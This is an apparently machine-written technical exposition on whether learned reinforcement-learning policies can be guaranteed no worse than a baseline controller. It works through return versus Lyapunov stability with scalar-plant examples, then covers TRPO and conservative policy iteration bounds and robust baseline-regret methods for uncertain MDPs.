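# Guaranteeing that a learned policy is no worse than a baseline controller: policy improvement and closed-loop stability under model uncertainty

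## Return and stability as two ways to compare a learned policy with a baseline

Reinforcement learning methods improve a rule for choosing actions by trying actions and recording the rewards or costs that follow. Control theory, an older engineering field, studies how to steer physical systems, such as aircraft, motors and chemical plants, using feedback from measurements. Both fields apply when a machine's operator considers replacing its working controller with a learned one. The existing controller is then the baseline. It may be far from the best possible, but it works, so the operator has good reason to want something proved about the replacement before switching.

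Some proofs show that the new controller will earn at least as much reward as the baseline, or fall short by no more than a stated amount. Others show that the machine under the new controller will settle at its target and stay there. Which kind researchers pursue has depended largely on their field. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as nearly synonymous with the search for optimality. Control engineers have historically ranked stability above optimality, partly because their literature contains many designs that are optimal on paper but too fragile to use. *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning* (Quan, 2026) similarly distinguishes a search for stability, which accepts any policy that satisfies an inequality, from reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that maximizes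 or minimizes an objective.

In general, a proof about return does not establish stability, or vice versa. A system whose state is a single number is enough to show why.

### Systems, policies and models

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum. The action u is whatever the controller can set, such as a motor torque. A policy π, which engineers call a controller, is a rule that picks the action from the current state, or from past measurements if it cannot observe the whole state. The system and the policy acting on it form the closed loop. With a fixed policy, the state determines the action, and the two together determine the next state x′, up to noise.

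Control engineers usually write the next state as x′ = f(x, u) plus a disturbance, where f is a fixed function. Reinforcement learning researchers usually use a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state that doesn't depend on earlier history. Both descriptions are dynamics models.

In practice, dynamics models are estimates. A designer who knows the mass of a robot arm to within a few per cent, or who has estimated transition probabilities from a few hundred samples, has a range of candidate models. The uncertainty set contains every model that remains possible, and a guarantee under model uncertainty has to hold for all of them. Model-based learning uses a dynamics model to compute a policy, with or without an uncertainty set. Model-free learning uses no dynamics model. As *Off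 Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, the learner cannot see the transition probabilities or the reward function and receives only a reward and the next state after each action.

### The improvement claim

At each step t the system produces a reward rₜ, or equivalently a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed. A discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expected discounted sum from a given state is the value function of the policy:

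V^π(x) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from x₀ = x.

The expectation E averages over noise in the dynamics and over any randomness in the policy. Starting states vary as well, so a single score for the policy needs a further average, over a distribution ρ of starting states:

J(π) = E[ V^π(x₀) ], with x₀ drawn from ρ.

This J(π) is the return. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues, 2022) gives the same averaged form, written as a cost, as the objective of modern reinforcement learning for robots. It also gives a practical reason to discount heavily, which is that problems with a smaller γ need less data. Discounting with γ below 1 also keeps the infinite sum finite. A constant reward R, for instance, adds up to R/(1−γ), the geometric series that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025)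 uses as an example.

A policy improvement guarantee against a baseline π₀ is then the inequality

J(π) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ,

where ζ ≥ 0 is the permitted shortfall, zero in the best case. If the policy comes from random data, the proof usually allows for unlucky data, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ. Under model uncertainty it must hold for each model in the uncertainty set, with both policies scored on the same model.

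### Stability, regions of attraction and Lyapunov functions

Suppose the target is the state x = 0 and a closed loop that starts there stays there. The target is stable if, for any chosen distance, every trajectory that starts close enough to the target stays within that distance of it for all time. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and every trajectory that starts close enough converges to it. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the trajectory converges to the target. An asymptotically stable target is globally asymptotically stable if its region of attraction is the whole state space.

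The system x′ = 2x + u, an example from *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025), illustrates these definitions. Without control input, the state doubles at each step. The policy u = −1.5x makes the closed loop x′ = 0.5x, so the state halves at each step from any starting point, and the loop is globally asymptotically stable.

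Now suppose the motor can only deliver actions between −1 and 1. Starting from x = 0.9, the same policy with its actions clipped to this range takes the state to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and on towards zero. Starting from 1.1, the state goes to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and keeps growing. The region of attraction has shrunk to the states strictly between −1 and 1, and no policy can enlarge it, because at x = 1 the strongest available action only holds the state in place.

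Following trajectories one by one cannot prove stability, since there are infinitely many of them. The standard tool, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, replaces them with a condition on single steps. A Lyapunov function L is a continuous function of the state with

- L(0) = 0, and L(x) > 0 everywhere else;
- L(f(x, π(x))) < L(x) for every x other than 0.

L is like an energy that the closed loop loses at every step until it reaches the target. If such a function exists, the target is asymptotically stable. For the halving policy, L(x) = x² works because x² falls to 0.25x² in one step. Often L decreases only on part of the state space. Trajectories that start in a bounded set of the form "all x with L(x) ≤ c" then stay in it if the set lies entirely inside that part, and the set belongs to the region of attraction.

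Finding L is the hard part. Routine procedures exist for linear systems, but for nonlinear ones, as Vernade and colleagues say, constructing L takes skill and experience, and a large share of the adaptive control literature of the past three decades consists of such constructions. The decrease condition also contains the dynamics f, so a designer with no model, or an uncertain one, cannot simply evaluate it.

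Noise complicates the definition of stability, since a state under constant disturbance never comes to rest. One common substitute is mean square stability. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it to mean that the expected squared distance from the target converges to zero for every starting state in some ball around the target. This definition averages over the noise but not over the starting states.

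The two guarantees differ in how they treat starting states and time. Return is an average over starting states and noise, with geometrically shrinking weights on future steps. Stability must hold from every starting state in a region and over unlimited time, with no step weighted less than another. If ρ is a continuous distribution, a single starting state from which the system diverges has probability zero and leaves J(π) unchanged, but it refutes stability on any region that contains it. Han and colleagues find the same gap in the theory of learning from limited data, where results typically bound the discounted sum of rewards but do not address closed-loop stability.

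### A cheaper policy that diverges

Return and stability can rank a policy and its baseline differently even when return is not averaged over starting states. Long and colleagues give the plant x′ = 2x + u a cost of x² + u² per step. In this example, the baseline is the halving policy u = −1.5x, and γ = 0.1.

Under the baseline each step costs x² + 2.25x² = 3.25x². The squared state shrinks by a factor of 0.25 per step and the discount contributes another 0.1, so the total from x₀ is

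3.25x₀² / (1 − 0.1 × 0.25) ≈ 3.33x₀².

Doing nothing, u = 0, costs only x² per step. The squared state grows fourfold each time, but the discount shrinks it tenfold, and the total is

x₀² / (1 − 0.1 × 4) ≈ 1.67x₀².

The policy that does nothing therefore has half the baseline's cost from every nonzero starting state, with no noise and a perfectly known model. An improvement guarantee with ζ = 0 holds, but the closed loop is unstable because the state doubles at each step.

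Like doing nothing, the optimal policy under this objective diverges at γ = 0.1, so even a good learning algorithm can arrive at an unstable policy. Long and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy gives roughly u = −0.27x at this γ, which costs 1.53x₀² and multiplies the state by about 1.73 per step. The optimal policy becomes stable only for γ above 1/3. The table compares these policies with two others on the same plant, with costs in multiples of x₀².

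| Policy | Next state | Cost at γ = 0.1 | Cost at γ = 1 | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u = −1.5x (baseline) | 0.5x | 3.33 | 4.33 | yes |
| u = 0 | 2x | 1.67 | infinite | no |
| u = −0.27x (optimal at γ = 0.1) | 1.73x | 1.53 | infinite | no |
| u = −2x | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | yes |
| u = −2.9x | −0.9x | 10.24 | 49.53 | yes |

The mechanism is visible in an identity that Westenbroek and colleagues derive. Write C(x) for the discounted cost from state x and ℓ(x) for the cost of the current step. By definition C(x) = ℓ(x) + γC(x′), and rearranging gives

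C(x′) − C(x) = [ (1 − γ)C(x) − ℓ(x) ] / γ.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the right-hand side is −ℓ(x), so the remaining cost falls at every step by exactly that step's cost. If ℓ is positive away from the target and C is finite and continuous, C is itself a Lyapunov function. With discounting, C falls only where the current step costs more than (1 − γ)C(x). The baseline meets this condition, since its step cost is 3.25x² and (1 − γ)C(x) is 0.9 × 3.33x² = 3x², but doing nothing does not, since its step cost is x² and (1 − γ)C(x) is 1.5x². Quan likewise concludes that global asymptotic stability is no longer guaranteed once γ drops below 1, and that any stability result then needs further conditions.

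The discount factor of 0.1 and the plant were both extreme. Practical discount factors usually lie above 0.9, but a plant that diverges more slowly can still have a finite discounted cost at those values. An uncontrolled plant x′ = ax with cost x² per step has a total discounted cost of x₀²/(1 − γa²), which is finite whenever γa² is below 1. If a = 1.01, the state grows by 1% per step and doubles roughly every 70 steps, yet the cost is finite for every γ up to about 0.98. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version for linear systems x′ = Ax + Bu under a policy u = Kx. Discounting amounts to evaluating the policy with the matrix √γ(A + BK) in place of A + BK, and the scaled matrix can be stable when the real one is not.

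When divergence has a finite discounted penalty, whether that penalty is lower than a stabilizing policy's depends on how heavily actions are penalized. Take a = 1.01 and γ = 0.95, where doing nothing gives a total penalty of about 32x₀². Suppose the plant accepts an action, so that x′ = 1.01x + u. With an action penalty of u², the stabilizing policy u = −0.02x reduces the total to about 14.5x₀². Raising the action penalty to 10,000u² increases the same policy's total to about 73x₀², which is worse than doing nothing. With realistic discount factors, return therefore favors an unstable policy mainly where instability is slow or control effort is heavily penalized.

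Under model uncertainty, a learned policy can have a lower cost than the baseline on every possible model and still be unstable on some of them. Suppose the designer knows only that the plant is x′ = ax + u with a between 1.6 and 2.4. The baseline u = −1.5x multiplies the state by a factor between 0.1 and 0.9, so it is stable on the whole uncertainty set. A learned policy u = −1.1x applies a smaller input for the same state. At γ = 0.1, its cost is between 2.27x₀² and 2.66x₀² depending on a, compared with 3.25x₀² to 3.54x₀² for the baseline. At the nominal value a = 2, the learned policy is stable and shrinks the state by a tenth per step, so a designer who checked only that value would miss that the state grows for any a above 2.1.

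### Bounded rewards and rare failures

In the examples so far, the cost grows with the square of the state, so the total cost becomes infinite if the state diverges fast enough. Many learning problems lack that safeguard because their rewards are bounded. Han and colleagues, for instance, use the squared distance from the target, clipped at a ceiling. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, the discounted sum always stays between −R_max/(1−γ) and R_max/(1−γ). Divergence can therefore lower the return by at most an amount on the order of R_max/(1−γ), however fast the state grows.

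Because this penalty is bounded, a policy that diverges from some starting states can still have a lower average cost than the baseline. Suppose the cost is at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, so the total discounted cost is at most 100. The baseline has a total cost of 10 from every start. The learned policy diverges from one start in fifty, with a total cost of 100, and has a total cost of 8 from the rest. Its average is 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 100 = 9.84, which is lower than the baseline's. The two averages would be equal if the learned policy diverged from about 2.2 per cent of starts.

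Late failures add even less to the discounted cost. A divergence that begins at step 500 can add at most 100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66. A policy that has a discounted cost of 8 over the first 500 steps and then diverges from every start would still average below 9.

A larger penalty for failure lowers the tolerable rate of immediate failures, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero. In the same example, raising the maximum penalty per step from 1 to 100 makes the worst total 10,000 and lowers the tolerable rate to about 0.02 per cent. According to *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025), people also choose rewards for the behaviour that maximizing them encourages, with stability no longer the ultimate aim, and some popular classes of reward lead to value functions that are not Lyapunov functions.

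### A stable policy that costs more

It is less surprising that a stabilizing policy can cost more than the baseline, since the definition of stability does not involve cost. On the plant x′ = 2x + u, the policy u = −2x brings the state to zero in a single step, which is as fast as possible. Its cost is 5x₀², compared with the baseline's 3.33x₀² at γ = 0.1 and 4.33x₀² without discounting, because the one large action has a high cost. The last policy in the table, u = −2.9x, overshoots the target at every step and reduces the size of the error by only a tenth each time. It is also globally asymptotically stable, but its undiscounted cost is more than eleven times the baseline's.

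Designers who use Lyapunov functions can prove that a policy is stable without learning how its return compares with the baseline's. Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, observe that the cost function plays no explicit part in the basic method, in which the designer invents a control law and then finds a Lyapunov function for it. Their example is a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it has to swing back and forth to build up energy. If the Lyapunov function is the negative of the mechanical energy, applying full torque in the direction of motion gives the steepest decrease at every instant. However, this does not minimize the time to reach the upright position, and on its own it is not guaranteed to get there. A steep decrease in one Lyapunov function is therefore a poor proxy for low cost.

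For each of the following cases, we therefore ask how far the new policy's return can fall below the baseline's, and for which dynamics models and with what probability that bound holds. We also ask from which starting states the closed loop under the new policy converges to its target, and for which models.

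## Trust region policy optimization and the bound on changes in return

Many model-free algorithms change a policy in small steps, each computed from data collected with the current policy. The current policy is then the baseline for each step, and an improvement guarantee must show that the step does not lower the return. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 algorithm, has a well-known guarantee of this kind. It is a lower bound on the new policy's return, derived from an exact identity from 2002.

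### The performance difference lemma

Let Q^π(x, u) be the expected discounted return from taking action u in state x and following policy π from then on. The advantage of the action is

A^π(x, u) = Q^π(x, u) − V^π(x),

which is the gain from a single deviation from π. Averaged over the actions that π itself chooses, the advantage is zero.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the difference in return between any two policies is a discounted sum of advantages:

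J(π′) − J(π) = E[ A^π(x₀, u₀) + γA^π(x₁, u₁) + γ²A^π(x₂, u₂) + … ],

where the new policy π′ generates the states and actions, but the advantages are those of the old policy π. The proof takes a few lines. By definition, A^π(xₜ, uₜ) is the expected value of rₜ + γV^π(xₜ₊₁) − V^π(xₜ). Multiply this by γᵗ and add up over t. The term γV^π(x₁) from step 0 cancels against −γV^π(x₁) from step 1, and so on down the line. What remains is the discounted sum of rewards under π′ minus V^π(x₀), and averaging over starting states gives J(π′) − J(π). The cancellation also leaves a remainder γᵀV^π(x_T) at the last step T, which has to vanish as T grows. Bounded rewards and γ < 1 ensure that it does.

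We can check this on the plant x′ = 2x + u, with cost x² + u² and γ = 0.1. Doing nothing for one step and then returning to the halving policy costs x² + 0.1 × 3.33 × (2x)² = 2.33x². Following the halving policy throughout costs 3.33x², so the advantage of doing nothing is x². If the controller instead does nothing at every step, the discounted advantages add up to x₀²/(1 − 0.1 × 4) = 1.67x₀², which equals the difference between the two policies' costs.

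The lemma implies that a policy with a non-negative expected advantage at every state is at least as good as the old one. Classical policy iteration meets this condition because it computes exact values and then picks the best action in every state. With estimated values, some states will usually violate it. Kakade and Langford quote a standard result that value errors of at most e in any state can lower the greedy policy's return by up to 2γe/(1 − γ), or 198e at γ = 0.99.

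### Conservative policy iteration

The lemma is hard to use directly because its states come from the new policy, which has not run yet. A learner has data only from the old one. The usual substitute is the surrogate

S(π′) = J(π) + E[ Σₜ γᵗ A^π(xₜ, uₜ) ], with states from π and actions from π′.

According to *Safe Policy Iteration*, similar policies produce similar state distributions, and when the state distributions are similar, the old policy's action values give a good estimate of the new policy's performance.

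Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, keeps the policies similar by mixing. It finds a candidate policy π_c with a high average advantage over the states that π visits, and the new policy then follows π_c with probability α at each step and π otherwise. If 𝔸 is that average advantage and ε_c is the largest absolute expected advantage of π_c at any state, then

J(new) − J(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [ 𝔸 − 2αγε_c / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ].

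The gain is proportional to α and the penalty roughly to α², so a small enough α always yields an improvement if 𝔸 is positive. Kakade and Langford scale returns by 1 − γ, so that rewards between 0 and R give returns in the same range, and show that α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R). With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the new policy uses the candidate's action on average once in 4,000 steps, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

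The full algorithm estimates 𝔸 from trajectories and, to account for sampling error, stops when the estimate is too small to trust. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update improves the return, and the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/e² rounds, where e is the accuracy with which it can find good candidates. For e = 0.1 and R = 1, the limit is 7,200 rounds.

The algorithm restarts the system in states drawn from a distribution the designer chooses, preferably a spread-out one, and guarantees an improvement in the return averaged over that distribution. This is a drawback for an operator with a working baseline, because Kakade and Langford say that it is not possible in general to improve both this average and the return from the usual starting states at every update.

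### The bound for general policies

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, since each update adds another network to the mixture. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, removed the restriction. They measure the change in the policy by total variation distance, which at a given state is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities. Let α be the largest total variation distance between π and π′ at any state, and ε the largest absolute advantage |A^π(x, u)| for any state and action. Then

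J(π′) ≥ S(π′) − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².

The proof samples actions from both policies using the same random numbers, with the draws coordinated so that the actions match with probability at least 1 − α at every state.

In any single state, the advantages of π average to zero over its own actions, so the expected advantage of π′ can differ from zero only because the two policies sometimes draw different actions. This happens with probability at most α, and each time it changes the advantage by at most 2ε. The expected advantage of π′ is therefore at most 2αε in absolute value.

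If the policies have agreed at every step before t, both runs are in the same state, and the surrogate has no error at step t. The policies disagree before step t with probability at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. After a disagreement, the two runs may be in different states, and the expected advantages in those states differ by at most 2 × 2αε = 4αε. The error at step t is therefore at most 4αε(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ).

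Since 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ is at most αt, the discounted sum over all steps is at most 4α²ε Σ tγᵗ = 4α²εγ/(1 − γ)². One factor of α is the chance that the policies disagree at the current step, and the other is the chance, per step, that they disagreed earlier. The γ in the numerator appears because no earlier disagreement is possible at step 0. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of steps that count towards the return, and the other reflects how long the effects of a disagreement can last.

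With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the penalty for a policy change of α = 0.01 is 3.96. The surrogate gain is at most 2αε/(1 − γ) = 2, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement even if the new policy shifts probability from the worst action to the best in every state. The table gives the best case for several values of α.

| α | Largest surrogate gain | Penalty | Largest certified gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
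| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.0025 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 3.96 | none |
| 0.07 | 14.0 | 194 | none |

The certified gain vanishes at α = (1 − γ)/(2γ), about 0.005, and is never more than ε/(4γ), about a quarter of the largest advantage. These limits are partly due to a loose simplification in the last line of the proof. Using the exact sum instead reduces the penalty at α = 0.01 from 3.96 to 1.99, but raises the threshold only to about 0.01.

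The bound is also uninformative for the deterministic controllers that engineers normally use. If two deterministic policies choose different actions at some state, their total variation distance there is 1, however close the actions are, and the penalty is 39,600. For the bound to be informative, both policies have to randomize. If they draw a scalar action from normal distributions with the same spread, α = 0.005 allows the mean to move by about one eightieth of a standard deviation. Some such restriction is unavoidable for certain systems. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that for a chaotic double pendulum, the return as a function of the policy parameters has a fractal structure, so tiny changes in a controller can have large effects.

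The inequality holds for every MDP, so it needs no uncertainty set. However, the surrogate and ε must come from the real system, and bounds for policies trained in a learned model include an extra term for the model's error. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) starts from a version of the inequality to train agents based on large language models.

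### From the theorem to the algorithm

Maximizing the right-hand side of the bound at each update cannot lower the return. Keeping the old policy makes both the surrogate gain and the penalty zero, so the maximum is at least J(π). Schulman and colleagues prove this for a version of the bound that uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The KL divergence is at least as large as the square of the total variation distance. They then use a different algorithm from the one they analysed, because the analysed algorithm would take very small steps.

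TRPO differs from the algorithm justified by the theorem in three main ways. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, set to 0.01 in all the experiments, with γ = 0.99. It applies this limit to the average over visited states, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. It also estimates the advantages from sampled trajectories, while the theorem assumes exact values. TRPO computes each update approximately, using a linear model of the surrogate to choose the direction and then a line search to shorten the step until the estimated surrogate improves and the KL limit holds. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, an occasional large step caused a "catastrophic degradation of performance."

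Any one of the three changes breaks the proof. A KL divergence of 0.01 allows a total variation distance of up to about 0.07. At that distance, shown in the last row of the table, the penalty is 14 times the largest possible gain. Limiting only the average divergence also allows large changes in rare states. A state that accounts for one visit in a thousand can have a divergence of 10 while the average stays at 0.01. These rare states may be the ones near the edge of the region of attraction, which a well-behaved baseline seldom visits. Finally, the line search can check only the estimated surrogate, which may rise when the true surrogate falls.

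Sampling error is the easiest of these problems to handle in theory, since Kakade and Langford already do so. For approximate value estimates more generally, *Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation and Theoretical Guarantees* (2023) derives a necessary and sufficient condition on the estimation error under which its lower bound can guarantee that some update improves the policy. If the error is too large, no step size gives this guarantee.

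### A bound on average divergence

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought the theory closer to the algorithm with a bound that uses the average divergence. A 2016 note, *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016), had already proposed a bound of this type. Write D for the total variation distance averaged over the discounted distribution of states under the old policy, and ε′ for the largest absolute expected advantage of the new policy at any state. Then

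J(π′) ≥ S(π′) − 2γε′D/(1 − γ)².

Since ε′ is at most 2αε and D is at most α, the earlier bound follows as a special case. The bound tightens most when the policy changes only in rarely visited states. Suppose that γ = 0.99, ε = 1, and the policy changes by a total variation distance of 0.5 only in states that make up 0.1 per cent of discounted visits. The penalty falls from 9,900 to at most 9.9. However, the surrogate gain is at most 0.1, so the bound still cannot certify an improvement if ε′ is near its upper limit. ε′ is still a maximum over all states, and at γ = 0.99 it must be below about 1 per cent of ε before any improvement can be certified.

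Achiam and colleagues also derive a worst case for the update that TRPO approximates. With a limit κ on the average KL divergence and exact advantages, the return can fall by at most √(2κ)γε′/(1 − γ)² in one update. They present this as a guarantee for trust region methods in general. At the settings that Schulman and colleagues used, κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,400ε′. The performance difference lemma alone limits the fall to ε′/(1 − γ) = 100ε′, with no restriction on the step. With γ = 0.99, the worst-case bound is tighter than this only when κ is below about 0.00005. The bound does justify the form of the constraint, but at these settings it gives no useful numerical assurance to someone with a baseline to protect.

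### Whether practical updates improve the return

The evidence that trust region updates work is therefore mainly experimental. Schulman and colleagues trained neural network policies for simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots, and TRPO learned all three gaits. A natural policy gradient method, which uses a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a fixed KL limit, did well on the easier tasks but did not learn to hop or walk forward. Only the cart-pole balancing problem was small enough to enforce the KL limit at every state. There, the stricter limit made learning somewhat slower than a limit on the average KL, but the results were otherwise similar. Schulman and colleagues conclude that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement," and Achiam and colleagues write that trust region steps usually do. However, the learning curves are averages over five runs, which can hide a decline in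 a single run, and they do not show how often an individual update lowered the return.

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) examines both TRPO and its simpler successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO replaces the KL limit with a clipped objective, which gives no further gain from an update once the ratio of new to old action probabilities leaves a set range. According to *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019), the study found that gradient estimates correlated poorly with the true gradients, value networks predicted inaccurately, and the surrogate landscape often failed to match that of the true reward. Trust region theory does not formally account for any of these problems, although the methods still train working policies.

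PPO does not reliably enforce its own trust region either. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) explains that clipping removes the gradient once a probability ratio is outside the range, so an update that overshoots may never be corrected, and the largest ratios can go well past the limit during training. It finds no strong correspondence between enforcing a trust region and improving the policy. Sun and Ellis (2023), in *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies*, argue that a different constraint can replace the trust region without losing the guarantee of monotonic improvement; their algorithm outperformed both TRPO and PPO in their tests. We think limiting the step size probably contributes to the practical success of these methods, but the theorem explains little of that success quantitatively.

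### Certified value estimates

A more recent approach changes how the algorithm estimates values rather than the step size. In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025, first titled "Reliable Critics"), Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues observe that the classical guarantees require accurate values for essentially every state and action, which a neural network or other approximation cannot provide.

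Reliable policy iteration maintains an estimate f of Q that is deliberately too low. Let Tf be the one-step update of f, which is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of f at the next state and action under the current policy. The algorithm only allows estimates with f ≤ Tf. Applying T preserves the inequality, so f ≤ Tf ≤ T(Tf) and so on. This sequence converges to the policy's true Q, so any allowed f is a lower bound on it. Among the allowed estimates that are nowhere below the previous one, the algorithm picks the one farthest from the previous estimate, then acts greedily with respect to it.

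The true return can decrease, but not below the current estimate, and the estimates never decrease. Relative to a fixed baseline, the permitted shortfall ζ is the gap between the baseline's true return and the first certified estimate of it. The size of this gap depends on how well the function class fits. A second version with mixture updates has a bound for each step, but Eshwar and colleagues point out that this bound also measures improvement from the certified estimate, not from the old policy's true return. If the function class contains no admissible improvement, the algorithm may stagnate.

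Checking f ≤ Tf exactly requires the transition probabilities, so the theorem applies to the model-based setting. In an inventory problem with 50 states and known transitions, reliable policy iteration reached the best average final return of the methods compared, although two other methods estimated values more accurately. For model-free learning, Eshwar and colleagues turn the inequality into a penalty during training. On a simulated walking robot, this gave a final return of about 320, compared with about 200 for a standard method. The estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns, but not always, so the guarantee did not carry over.

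### Why the conclusion does not mention stability

The proof of the trust region bound relies on bounded advantages and discounting, and does not use the state's distance from a target. The performance difference lemma requires γᵀV^π(x_T) to vanish as T grows, which happens on any trajectory, convergent or not, if values are bounded. Once the two policies have disagreed, the proof does not track the states that follow and uses only the fact that no advantage exceeds ε. A state that has drifted slightly therefore has the same maximum effect on the bound as one that has diverged by a factor of a million. Discounting then makes the sum over unlimited time finite. The bound is void for an unbounded quadratic cost because ε is infinite. Clipping the cost makes the bound applicable, but also limits how much divergence can affect the return.

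Without discounting, the proof needs an assumption about the closed loop instead. *ACPO* (2023) derives similar bounds for the long-run average reward by assuming that the closed loop is ergodic, meaning roughly that it settles into a single long-run distribution over states from any start. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) states the bounds under the same condition. The condition applies to the new policy as well as the old, so an operator would have to establish ergodicity for both before using the bound.

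Conservative updates can also lead gradually from a stable policy to an unstable one while the return improves every time. On the plant x′ = 2x + u with γ = 0.1, start from the halving policy and let each update mix in 2 per cent of doing nothing. If w is the total probability of doing nothing, the cost from x₀ is

(3.25 − 2.25w)x₀² / (0.975 − 0.375w),

which falls steadily from 3.33x₀² at w = 0 to 1.67x₀² at w = 1. The expected squared state, meanwhile, changes by a factor of 0.25 + 3.75w per step. It reaches 1 at w = 0.2, where the cost is 3.11x₀² and still falling. The twelfth update takes w past that value, and the closed loop is no longer mean square stable.

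## Improving on a baseline when transition probabilities are uncertain

A learner that uses trust region updates runs every new policy on the real system and collects fresh data before the next update. Many operators can't allow that. They have a log of what the baseline did, and they want a guarantee before the new policy runs for the first time. Researchers call this problem safe policy improvement, where "safe" refers only to return. The learner must use only the log to find a policy π that satisfies J(π) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ.

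Two well-known methods solve this problem for finite MDPs. Both estimate the transition probabilities from the log and account for possible estimation error. One searches for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the baseline, and the other copies the baseline wherever the data are scarce.

### An uncertainty set from sample counts

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) starts from an estimated model and an error function e(x, u) that bounds the L1 distance between the estimated and true distributions of the next state after action u in state x. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance and so at most 2. If an action has two possible outcomes with estimated probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, an error of 0.1 means that the true probability of the first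 outcome lies between 0.75 and 0.85. The uncertainty set contains every model that satisfies these bounds at every state and action.

The limits can come from engineering knowledge or from sample counts. For n states, m actions and N(x, u) recorded uses of action u in state x, Petrik and colleagues show that

e(x, u) = √( (2/N(x, u)) × log(n m 2ⁿ/δ) )

puts the true model inside the uncertainty set with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor 2ⁿ is there because the proof guards against an error on every possible subset of next states. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.1, an error of 0.1 takes about 4,800 samples of each state-action pair. With 12 samples or fewer, the formula gives a limit above 2, which says nothing.

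An MDP with such a set is called a robust MDP. The usual way to solve one is to imagine an opponent, called nature, who picks transition probabilities from the set to minimize the return. Under an L1 limit, nature does this by shifting up to e/2 of the probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. Because nature chooses separately for each state and action, a modified value iteration finds the policy with the best worst-case return in polynomial time.

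### Scoring both policies on the same model

The policy with the best worst-case return may still be worse than the baseline on the true model, because nothing in the calculation refers to the baseline. Petrik and colleagues therefore maximize the worst-case difference. Writing J(π, M) for the return of π on model M, they look for the policy that attains

max over π of min over M of [ J(π, M) − J(π₀, M) ],

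with M ranging over the uncertainty set. The bracket with its sign reversed is the policy's regret against the baseline, so they call the method robust baseline regret minimization.

If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline. The baseline's difference from itself is 0 on every model, so the maximum worst-case difference over policies is at least 0. The chosen policy attains this maximum, and its true difference can only be equal or higher. The permitted shortfall ζ is therefore zero. If the set comes from sample counts, this guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

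An older test accepts a new policy only if its worst return over the set of models is at least the baseline's best return over the set, so it can compare the two policies on different models. This is also safe, but much stricter, and the baseline itself fails the test whenever its return varies across the set. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, both policies pass through a state with uncertain transitions, and the baseline ends up with a return of 10 or −10. The better policy gains 1 more in an earlier, well-understood state, for a return of 11 or −9. It is better by 1 on every model, but the test compares −9 with 10 and rejects it. With different numbers, the missed improvement can be arbitrarily large.

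Another of their examples has two possible models and a single decision that matters. The returns, without discounting, are as follows.

| Policy | Return on model 1 | Return on model 2 | Guaranteed improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the first action | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the second action | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each action with probability 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

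The first action improves on the baseline only if model 1 is true, and the second only if model 2 is true. If the policy takes the first action with probability p, it gains p on model 1 and 1 − p on model 2. The guaranteed gain is the smaller of the two, which is largest at p = 1/2. No deterministic policy guarantees any gain. Ordinary MDPs always have a deterministic optimal policy, but when transition probabilities are uncertain, a search restricted to deterministic controllers can miss all the available improvement. The stricter test would reject the randomized policy too, since its worst return of 1.5 is below the baseline's best return of 2.

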